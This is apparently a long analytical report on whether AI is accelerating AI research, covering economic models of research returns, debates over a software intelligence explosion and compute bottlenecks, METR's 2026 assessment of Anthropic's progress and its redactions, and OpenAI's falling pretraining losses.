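Halving the doubling time takes a twelvefold uplift even with equal weights, and about a 42-fold uplift with a weight of one third. Cunningham and colleagues also cite forecasts from August 2025 in which experts gave a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters 8%, that growth in effective compute would accelerate threefold by 2029. In this example, tripling the growth rate would require efficiency to improve about six times as fast as usual.

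The doubling times in the table apply only at first. Suppose that a and b are both 1, that research input would triple every year without AI, and that AI keeps it at twice what it would otherwise have been. Efficiency starts to improve twice as fast, but the faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner. After t years, efficiency is 2 − 3^(−t) times what it would have been without AI. The table compares this with a case in which AI's effect keeps growing.

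| Growth in efficiency | AI always doubles research input | AI doubles research input at first, and its effect triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 5x | 9x |
| Second year | 3.4x | 9x |
| Third year | 3.1x | 9x |

With the constant uplift, the doubling time of effective compute rises from 2.2 months back to 2.8 within a year and to 3.0 within two. Efficiency ends up twice as high as it would have been without the uplift, then grows at its old rate. A constant uplift therefore produces a one-time gain, worth about three months of progress in this example, which takes a few years to arrive in full.

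The faster pace lasts only if the uplift keeps growing. If labour has a weight of one half, the labour uplift in the last column starts at 4 and grows ninefold every year. The gains that technical workers reported in METR's survey grew far more slowly. Even if AI's effect on research input grew only 1.5x a year, efficiency would eventually grow 4.5x a year instead of 3x, and effective compute would double every 2.7 months.

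### Forethought's estimates for fully automated research

Forethought, a research organisation, studies what happens if AI can do all AI research while the number of chips stays fixed. It calls self-accelerating progress under these conditions a "software intelligence explosion". Whether one happens depends mainly on the return to research, which Forethought estimates by comparing past efficiency gains with growth in the number of researchers.

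| Field | Estimated return to research |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Forethought gives the most weight to image recognition. It then raises the estimate because these figures leave out improvements made after pretraining, such as better prompts and tools, and because better methods also give models new abilities. Either adjustment could double the return, so Forethought's best guess is about 1 to 4.

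However, researchers made the past gains while their computing power was growing quickly, and some of those gains may have come from the better hardware. Forethought lowers its estimate to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware. That range extends both below and above 1, so we can't tell from the historical data whether progress would speed up or slow down.

Progress could be fast for a while even with a return below 1. Forethought puts the present doubling time of software efficiency at about six months and guesses that full automation might cut it to one or two months. If the first doubling took a month and the return were 0.7, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Those five doublings would raise efficiency about 30-fold in under a year. With a return of 3, the three doublings after the first would take 19, 12 and 8 days.

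If experiments need a fixed supply of chips, AI can increase only the labour part of research input, so the return to research has to be multiplied by labour's weight. With a weight of one third, Forethought's figure of 1.4 for image recognition becomes 0.47, well below the threshold. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) makes a similar correction, which cuts the return about threefold, to below 1, according to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum.

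Tom Davidson replies in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that better methods also reduce the compute each experiment needs. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs then grow with efficiency, and the original condition applies again.

This reply works only if researchers can learn what they need from experiments that are small compared with the largest training runs. The number of experiments close to frontier size depends on the supply of chips, and better methods don't change it. Davidson points out that such experiments have become scarcer over the past ten years because training runs grew faster than the world's chip supply, yet methods kept improving. OpenAI also predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

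Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether labour can replace compute. In their baseline model, it readily can. In a second model, which accounts for the size of frontier models, progress requires both. The result therefore depends on whether to account for frontier model size, which is itself disputed.

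The Cobb-Douglas formula may overstate research input, because it assumes that enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. A more general formula, CES, can cap research input when compute is fixed. Its parameter ρ is 0 for Cobb-Douglas and becomes more negative as the inputs become harder to substitute for each other. The table shows how much research input grows when labour increases, with labour and compute weighted equally.

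| Increase in labour | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 2.0x | 1.9x | 1.8x | 1.6x |
| 100x | 10x | 6.0x | 3.9x | 2.0x |
| 10,000x | 100x | 15x | 5.3x | 2.0x |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 32x | 5.7x | 2x |

The columns give nearly the same result for a fourfold uplift, so today's uplift figures can't show which column is right, even though the columns give very different results for what millions of AI researchers could do.

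Epoch AI has pointed to an estimate of −0.4 from American manufacturing. Davidson thinks the value for AI research is between −0.2 and 0. Studies of other industries typically cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, and they measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. He cites a survey by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company. The median answer was six times. This is a small sample of guesses, but it suggests that researchers' ability could matter more than their number.

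**Time to retrain.** A frontier model takes months to train, and if every improvement required a new training run, progress could not get much faster than the runs themselves. But developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. With a 30-fold gain, for example, they could finish in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left to improve the model. Davidson made the same argument in a 2023 talk at Anthropic, and added that many improvements, such as better prompts and tools, need no new pretraining.

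If each run took half as long as the one before, starting from three months, any number of runs would fit into six months. But each halving would use up one doubling of efficiency just to save time. Retraining would therefore delay acceleration, and could prevent it if efficiency gains were too small to keep shortening the runs.

Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10% to 40%, allowing for limited compute. He defines it as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware, which means doubling in less than 22 days on average.

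### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI's present contribution is strong enough to keep accelerating progress without growth in other inputs. They multiply three quantities:

- the return to research
- the increase in research effort from a more capable model
- the increase in capability from better algorithms

If the product is above 1, progress accelerates by itself.

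They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research input both seem to have tripled every year. At that return, each doubling of efficiency must also double research effort to keep the loop going. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of effective compute, or 4.5 points per doubling. The loop therefore needs about 15% more research effort for each point gained.

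They estimate the actual figure at 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If researchers now get four times as much done, as in the Mythos Preview survey, each point has added about 9% to their output. Multiplying the three quantities gives 0.56.

The true value is probably lower. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate. The uplift also applies only to human labour, which is just part of research effort. If labour has a weight of one half, the 9% becomes 4.3% and the product becomes 0.28.

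A second method also gives a low estimate of how much each index point adds to total research effort. Older estimates of the trade-off between better models and more computing at inference suggest that a one-point gain is as useful as having 15% to 30% more AI researchers. If companies spend 20% of their research budgets on running AI researchers, each point adds 3% to 6% to total research effort. Even with the higher estimate, that share would have to be 50% for each point to add 15%.

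The loop seems to be getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less. An average of 9% over 16 points is also consistent with a recent rise. If the uplift had been 1.5 after the first ten points and 4 after all 16, each of the last six would have added about 16%, just above the threshold. With labour at half weight, that figure would be only 8%, below the threshold.

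The threshold is also uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency grows 10x a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, and research input still triples, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%. The 9% from the survey would then be enough. But effective compute would also grow 50x a year, and at 6.5 points per logarithmic unit the index should rise 25 points a year, whereas it has risen about 14 to 16. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year instead, the predicted rise is about 18 points, which is much closer.

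A loop that can't sustain itself may still shorten the doubling time. If the product is a constant k, efficiency in the model grows 1/(1 − k) times as fast in the long run as it would without AI, because each gain leads to a further, smaller gain. A product of 0.28 makes efficiency grow about 1.4 times as fast, and a product of 0.56 about 2.3 times as fast. In the illustrative example, effective compute would double every 2.7 months in the first case and every 2.0 months in the second, instead of every 3.1 months.

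In a July note from METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft". They don't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The threshold may be crossed well before any acceleration is measurable. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point using a number that shows whether improvements grow or shrink from one development cycle to the next, like the reproduction number epidemiologists use for infections. Suppose efficiency doubles in 7.6 months and each later doubling takes 5% less time. After five doublings, nearly three years later, the doubling time would still be 5.9 months, a change that could easily be lost in the noise of current estimates.

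### Why an acceleration might stop early

AI may improve some parts of model development much more than others. If two steps each use half of the computing power and AI cuts what one of them needs by a factor of 100, the total falls by only about half. Further gains on that step then save almost nothing. Some steps also have a natural limit. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

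Agents may also run out of ideas sooner than people do. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that can pick only the low-hanging apples. METR tested agents on NanoGPT, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human labour costs about $2,500 per 1% gain in speed, but extra spending on it keeps producing gains for longer. The agents' results come from a single run on one task, so newer agents or other kinds of research could give different results.

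*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that better algorithms might also need larger training runs to be useful. If so, AI researchers with a fixed number of chips could discover excellent methods that they couldn't use. Cunningham and colleagues explain the same evidence differently, suggesting that companies may have developed methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. If compute stopped growing, companies would have a reason to look for methods that work at smaller scale.

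Even a lasting acceleration could be limited to some kinds of work. Models might become much better at optimising code and at other work that a computer can check, while their judgement and their work in messy settings improve slowly. The doubling time of algorithmic efficiency would then fall without a similar change in the tasks AI can do in other areas.

### Evidence that would decide between the models

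The forecasts differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions, and most of these are testable.

| Assumption | Who relies on it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Small experiments are a good enough guide to large training runs | Forethought | Methods that work in small experiments often fail at full scale |
| Research needs experiments close to frontier size | Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion | Methods keep improving at the usual pace where compute has stopped growing |
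| Returns measured on human research also apply to AI research | Forethought, Cunningham and colleagues | Agents' gains level off much sooner than people's across many kinds of research |
| One index point adds less than 15% to research effort | Cunningham and colleagues, in concluding that the loop doesn't yet sustain itself | Trials of successive models show larger gains in research output |

Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning research teams different amounts of compute to measure directly how much the need to run experiments limits progress. Few companies are likely to accept the cost. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper alternative, in which a company asks its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

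If labour's weight is one third, doubling the number of researchers should give 1.26 times the progress, doubling compute 1.59 times, and doubling both twice as much. The answers could also show how well one input replaces the other, but only if they were very precise, because different assumptions give similar results. With equal weights, doubling one input gives 1.41 times the progress under Cobb-Douglas and 1.33 times when ρ is −1, even though in the second case extra labour alone can never more than double progress.

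## Anthropic's pace in 2026: from Claude Mythos Preview to METR's assessment

Anthropic's records for 2026 let us compare these models of research with measured progress. The company scores its AI models on the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and in the autumn it let METR examine the data behind the scores.

The AECI works like the public index, but Anthropic adds unreleased models and internal benchmarks that outsiders cannot run. Both additions help detect a change of pace. Harder internal benchmarks can separate strong models that all score near the top on public benchmarks, and unreleased models show progress months before customers see it.

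But nobody outside Anthropic can recalculate the AECI scores. Anthropic's developers may also pay more attention to their own benchmarks than to other people's, which would raise the company's scores more on the AECI than on the public index. The two indexes also use different scales, so their slopes can't be compared.

### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Until April 2026, Anthropic's best models lay close to a straight line on the AECI. Anthropic fitted the line to eight models, the last of them Claude Opus 4.6, and it rose 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, scored 5.8 points above that line, equal to about five months of progress at the old rate. Opus 4.6 had come out only two months earlier.

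To estimate the change of pace, Anthropic fitted one slope up to a chosen model and another from that model onwards, and the result depends heavily on which model it chose.

| Where the new slope begins | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86x |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28x |

Suppose, for example, that the old trend rises 15 points a year and the newest model is 6 points above it. If the new slope begins two months before that model, it has to rise 8.5 points in two months, which is 3.4 times the old rate. For the same score, the ratio is 2.1 if the new slope begins four and a half months before the model, and 1.4 if it begins a year before.

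The ratio of 4.28 therefore reflects little more than the gap between two models. It would be an extreme forecast, because at the old rate of five index points per doubling of METR's time horizon, 67.4 points a year would double the horizon every 27 days. METR's later estimate for the whole year was less than half of 4.28x.

### Model size, public scores and Opus 4.7

Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research and did not say what its researchers had found. Outsiders proposed the simpler explanation that Mythos Preview was bigger. Leaked information placed it in a new tier above the Opus models. When a company trains a larger model than before, its index jumps once and then rises at the old rate. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also suspected that Anthropic had scaled up or improved its pretraining. A training run of about 10^27 FLOP would have been roughly on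 Epoch AI's trend for the industry's largest runs, but could still have been a large step for Anthropic.

Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller model that came nine days after Claude Mythos Preview, scored 1.0 point above the earlier trend line, or about four weeks of progress. This fits the explanation that Mythos Preview jumped ahead because of its size, since Anthropic's smaller models had stayed close to the trend.

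Some readers also took Opus 4.7 as evidence that Mythos Preview had not sped up Anthropic's research. That inference is weaker, because although staff probably had Mythos Preview for some time before the announcement, most of the work on Opus 4.7 must have been done before that. Anthropic may also have trained Opus 4.7 partly on Mythos Preview's outputs. If so, Opus 4.7 might have fallen below the line without Mythos Preview, and its place on the line would be weak evidence about research speed.

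The jump also looked smaller on public benchmarks. Todd found Mythos Preview roughly on trend on the public index, and Naam got a less impressive result than Anthropic's when he converted the AECI scores to the public scale. His conversion may contain errors, since the score he shows for Claude 3 Opus differs from the published one. But if Anthropic had tuned its models to its internal benchmarks, we would expect the jump to look smaller on public ones.

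In April, then, a one-time gain explained the data about as well as a faster rate did. Only later models could tell them apart.

### Anthropic's own estimates from August to October

In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version gave a central estimate of the speedup just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR used figures from the confidential version to calculate a 1.97-fold speedup from one leading indicator, and thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

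The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. It drew attention because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets a threshold at double the rate of progress. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed their early-warning threshold.

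Anthropic then reported rising figures in two system cards, the technical reports it issues with its models. The September card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5x or more, and the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7x, according to Mowshowitz.

Estimates of this kind can differ because they use different baselines. The August statement compares Anthropic's research with what it would have been without AI. A ratio of slopes on the AECI compares progress now with progress in an earlier period. Suppose Anthropic's models now improve 1.9 times as fast as they used to. If more staff and some good ideas would have raised the pace to 1.2 times the old rate without AI, then AI makes progress only about 1.6 times as fast. If progress without AI would have slowed to 0.9 times the old rate because ideas were getting harder to find, then AI makes it about 2.1 times as fast.

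### What METR could examine

The main outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

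METR had far more to work with than an outsider usually gets. Mowshowitz reproduces its list, which includes:

- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks
- past data on algorithmic efficiency and on the strength of models after pretraining and RL
- training compute in many areas
- headcount, and which staff had contributed which advances
- code output, spending on AI agents, and staff surveys
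- internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously

METR also held about 15 interviews and met frequently with two Anthropic researchers working on this question. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

The most useful addition was a set of unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones by codename. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 between August and September, and Model 4 between September and October. METR also had data on an unreleased model from 2022.

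METR initially thought a large acceleration was unlikely because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on more compute, so other inputs would have had to grow remarkably fast to double the pace. METR explains this in the opening of its report, which is reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. The team still disagreed internally after seeing the evidence, but most of those who worked on the project came to believe that the pace had doubled.

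### How much faster the models were improving

METR estimates that Anthropic's AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as writing that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress over the past year as it did between October 2023 and October 2025.

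METR's overall judgement, which is separate from this calculation, is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x. Progress in the baseline period was already fast by older standards, because the period begins close to when Epoch AI dates the industry's previous acceleration.

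If the old rate was the 13.6 points a year that Anthropic gave in April, 1.9 times that rate is about 26 points a year. At five points per doubling, the time horizon's doubling time would fall from 4.4 months to 2.3 months. This conversion is rough because it relies on a relationship that Epoch AI observed for earlier models on the public index.

The jump at Mythos Preview accounts for less than half of the estimated speedup. A year at 1.9 times the old rate puts the best model 12.2 points above the old trend line. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, so other models must have added more than 6 points. But if the true figure is 1.5 times, the bottom of the confidence interval, the best model would be only 6.8 points above the line, and the April jump would account for nearly all of that.

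Unreleased models make the low end less likely. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at Anthropic's usual rate, but argues that the internal models rule this out. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR explained that the internal models are also why its figure is higher than the 1.7x in the Haiku 5.5 system card. The case for a faster rate, rather than a single jump, therefore depends largely on a few models that no outsider except METR has been able to study.

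### Why faster growth in training compute is an unlikely cause

Training compute can explain an acceleration only if it grows faster than before. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR had Anthropic's compute figures and is confident that faster compute growth did not cause the acceleration.

Such a cause would be hard to overlook, and the illustrative example shows why even without access to the figures. In that example, effective compute grows 15x a year, with 3x coming from better methods and 5x from more training compute. The index rises with the logarithm of effective compute, so doubling its slope would take growth of 15², or 225x, a year. If methods kept improving at 3x, training compute would have to grow 75x in a year instead of 5x. No company could buy or build chips that fast, and a much smaller departure from the trend would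 be obvious in its records.

If training compute kept growing at its usual rate, methods must have improved much faster. In the same example, they would have to improve 45x in a year instead of 3x. "Methods" here includes everything that gives a better model for the same training compute, such as cleaner data, better RL environments and a better division of compute between stages of training. A few large discoveries could produce such a gain in one year without making progress any faster the next year.

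METR's statement is about training compute, though. Research also uses compute for experiments and for running AI agents, and faster growth in that compute could have helped Anthropic find better methods.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the present acceleration, but calls the figure very uncertain. If progress is twice as fast as before, that share means AI's help alone would make it 1.8 times as fast, and everything else would add the remaining 0.2.

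Part of the argument for a large AI share is that training compute did not speed up. METR also considers its interviews and surveys consistent with AI having doubled the pace, and it believes that AI's contribution has grown over time. The 80% figure cannot be calculated from this evidence. Ruling out training compute leaves other possible causes, including more staff, more experiments and a run of good ideas. METR could check some of these against its data on headcount and on who contributed to past advances.

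The start of the acceleration is hard to attribute to AI. METR's faster slope begins in October 2025, but even in February 2026 Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research, according to the company's own index. METR accepts that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. The 80% figure can be right only if those causes faded and AI's help grew to replace them.

The figure also applies only to October 2026, not the whole year. If AI's share of the extra pace rose evenly from 10% to 80% over the year, it averaged 45%. AI would then account for less than half of the additional year of progress that Anthropic gained.

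In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. Staff had reported about a sixfold gain with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, and a fourfold gain with Mythos Preview in March. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, Infobae reports, because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

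The second reason matters even if every answer is accurate, because progress also depends on compute. The table uses both the previous section's illustrative model, with two weights for labour, and Greenblatt's formula, which gives labour a weight of 0.55. For the last row, the share of progress from methods is set to match Redwood's estimate that a fourfold uplift makes progress 1.75 times as fast.

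| Assumption | Pace of progress if the uplift is 12x | Uplift needed for a pace of 1.8x |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative model, labour weight 1/3 | 1.5x | 26x |
| Illustrative model, labour weight 1/2 | 2.0x | 9x |
| Greenblatt's formula | 2.9x | 4x |

A true twelvefold uplift is thus compatible with almost the whole range METR finds plausible. In the spring, Anthropic held that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of about 40, which is close to the first row. On that view, AI would account for only about half of a doubling even if the staff were right about the twelvefold gain. Either Anthropic was too pessimistic about how uplift turns into progress, or AI's share is well below 80%.

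**Compute for research.** In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% when the additional computing power given to researchers is counted separately. A company whose researchers get more done has a reason to give them more computing power, because extra ideas are worth little until someone tests them.

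Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour provides 55% of the gain, measured in logarithms. If the 80% METR assigned to AI belongs to AI and the matching compute together, AI's share is 55% of 80%, or 44%. Tadepalli says his conclusion doesn't depend on this exact formula.

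Whether that contradicts METR depends partly on what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought the compute because AI had made it more useful, one can reasonably credit AI with the result. The distinction matters more for anyone who wants to slow the process down, because on Tadepalli's account, limits on research compute would remove much of the acceleration even if AI models stayed as capable as they are. He favours rules that impose such limits. His argument is based on Anthropic's incentives, so figures for the company's actual spending on experiments could confirm or refute it.

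### Reasons the estimate may be too high

METR says it could be overestimating the acceleration, and one reason it gives is that Anthropic's growth rate may have been unusually low between 2023 and 2025. The acceleration is the ratio of the recent rate to the earlier one, so a low earlier rate makes it larger. If the models gained 26 points in the past year and the earlier rate was 15.5 points a year, as in one of Anthropic's fits from April, the ratio is 1.7 instead of 1.9.

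Bot Mutiny reports that different choices in the analysis produce estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x. This range extends below the confidence interval, and the low end matters most because at 1.1x there would be hardly any acceleration to explain.

METR's estimate depends on which companies' models it includes. With models from all developers, it gets 1.4x instead of 1.9x. METR offers two possible explanations. The AECI may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, in which case part of the recent gain isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make their models a poor standard for judging Anthropic's. The first explanation would lower the 1.9x estimate and the second would leave it intact, and averaging the two figures would be wrong in either case.

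The number of models is also small. A top model's score on the public index is uncertain by about ±3 points, and an error of that size in the newest model's score alone would move the ratio from 1.9 to 1.7 or 2.1. Errors in the scores of several recent models would matter more, especially if they all came from the same few hard benchmarks.

A fair estimate needs the same kind of date for every model, which is a complication when some models are unreleased. If an analysis dated older models by their release and the newest by the end of its training, it would place the newest too early. For example, if the newest model would normally have come out three months after training, the 26 points would belong to 15 months instead of 12, and the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5.

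Computers or language models can grade the tasks in the AECI, so METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks". Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's warning that the faster progress may not extend to messy tasks, which are harder to define. METR's tests of public models in the same month give the warning some support, since those models did worse on work that required judgement. RL also works best where a program can score the result, so a company that puts more effort into RL could double its pace on the AECI while its models improved at the old rate in everything else.

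The public index is only a partial check. Up to September, record-setting models from all companies stayed within 3 points of their earlier trend, but a company that starts behind the leader can speed up for a while without affecting the record. If Anthropic's unreleased models are as good as METR's estimate implies, their public successors should soon score above the old trend. At 1.9 times the industry's pace of 14 points a year, they would move about 6 points further above it every six months.

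### Reasons it may be too low

The 1.9x is an average over a year in which the pace may have been rising. If the pace rose steadily from the old rate in October 2025, an average of 1.9x means it had reached 2.8x by October 2026. METR says its estimate could be too low, and one reason it gives is evidence that some growth rates have recently increased further. A recent increase would also explain why METR would not be surprised by 3x.

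AI may also take over more research tasks, which could speed up progress. The estimate would then be a poor guide to 2027, even if it is right for 2026.

METR adds that growth on the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. This is compatible with Naam's finding that benchmarks overstate what AI can do at work. Naam's strongest evidence concerns the level of ability at one time, and a model can be much less useful than its benchmark scores suggest while its usefulness grows faster than they do. For example, an agent that finishes 95% of a job may save little time if a person has to find and repair the remaining 5%. A small gain in ability that let the agent finish the job would then save most of the person's time.

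### Bottlenecks over the next 12 months

METR considered whether limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute or data might stop further progress within a year. It found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in any of them. It isn't confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this part of the report, leaving only the conclusion public. That is unfortunate, because the disagreement over a software intelligence explosion depends largely on whether experiments need more chips than companies can supply, and Anthropic's records contain some of the best evidence on this question.

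The standard model of research implies that, even without bottlenecks, Anthropic's progress would slow from twice the old rate over a few years unless AI's contribution kept growing.

Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people rather than through fully autonomous work, but METR saw some indications that such work would soon contribute more. CNA reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

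Some forecasts based on the same evidence go much further. Todd extends Anthropic's automation figures and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full AI self-improvement less than a year away. Both projections assume that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work AI has already taken over. But AI can't yet contribute much alone to some stages of training, and these may be harder to automate because companies naturally automate the easier tasks first.

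### The redactions and Anthropic's response

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and freely state its main conclusions about risk.

In the published version, METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Readers have to trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal. Anthropic chose the redactions for confidentiality, so they did not necessarily make the case look stronger or weaker than it is. But they prevent independent researchers from checking the weakest steps, such as the 80% share and the view on bottlenecks, against the data.

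Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the decision in a statement printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, worsening the risks that concern METR.

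This is a sensible reason to withhold a training method, but a less convincing one to withhold evidence that would only help outsiders judge the size of the effect, such as the exact questions in a staff survey. Outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material is of each kind. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the redacted material.

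Anthropic also had commercial reasons to care how the findings looked. It was preparing to go public later in November, and investors might welcome rapid progress, though regulators might not. While METR was collecting its data, Amodei had called on the industry to slow down.

McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He did not dispute the estimate of a doubling. Cotra read the report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against that policy.

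## OpenAI's pretraining losses and their fall in 2026

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's assessment. A few weeks later, on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a measurement that companies usually keep secret. His essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* gave the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. A base model is what pretraining produces, before RL and other later training. Log-perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and late 2025, then fell sharply in 2026.

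### What the number measures

A base model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token is −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. A probability of 100% gives a loss of 0, 50% gives 0.69 and 10% gives 2.30. Log-perplexity is the average of these losses, and perplexity is e raised to that average. The table compares two models on four tokens.

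| Token (illustrative) | Probability from model A | Loss | Probability from model B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 0.05 | 96% | 0.04 |
| Second | 80% | 0.22 | 85% | 0.16 |
| Third | 40% | 0.92 | 50% | 0.69 |
| Fourth | 10% | 2.30 | 15% | 1.90 |
| Average (log-perplexity) | | 0.87 | | 0.70 |

Model A's perplexity is 2.4, so its average uncertainty equals that of a choice among 2.4 equally likely tokens. Model B's perplexity is 2.0. The fourth token is hard for both models to predict, and it accounts for more than half of B's advantage because the easy tokens leave little room for improvement.

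Pretraining adjusts a model's weights to reduce this same average on the training data, so measuring it on data the model has not seen directly tests how well pretraining worked. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI uses a fixed snapshot of its own code for the test.

The test doesn't measure the gains from reasoning, because the model has to predict each token of an existing file without any intermediate steps. OpenAI acknowledges that reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without lowering its perplexity. GPT-4 scored about 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and GPT-5 scored 150, a large gain in a period when OpenAI's pretraining losses barely changed.

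### A flat line and a steep one

The table gives approximate values from OpenAI's series. The perplexities are calculated on the usual assumption that the logarithms are natural ones.

| Model | Released | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Close to GPT-4's | About 2.5 |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 0.76 | 2.14 |
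| Internal model | Not released | 0.73 | 2.08 |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two connected lines to OpenAI's data for METR. Log-perplexity falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes the internal model.

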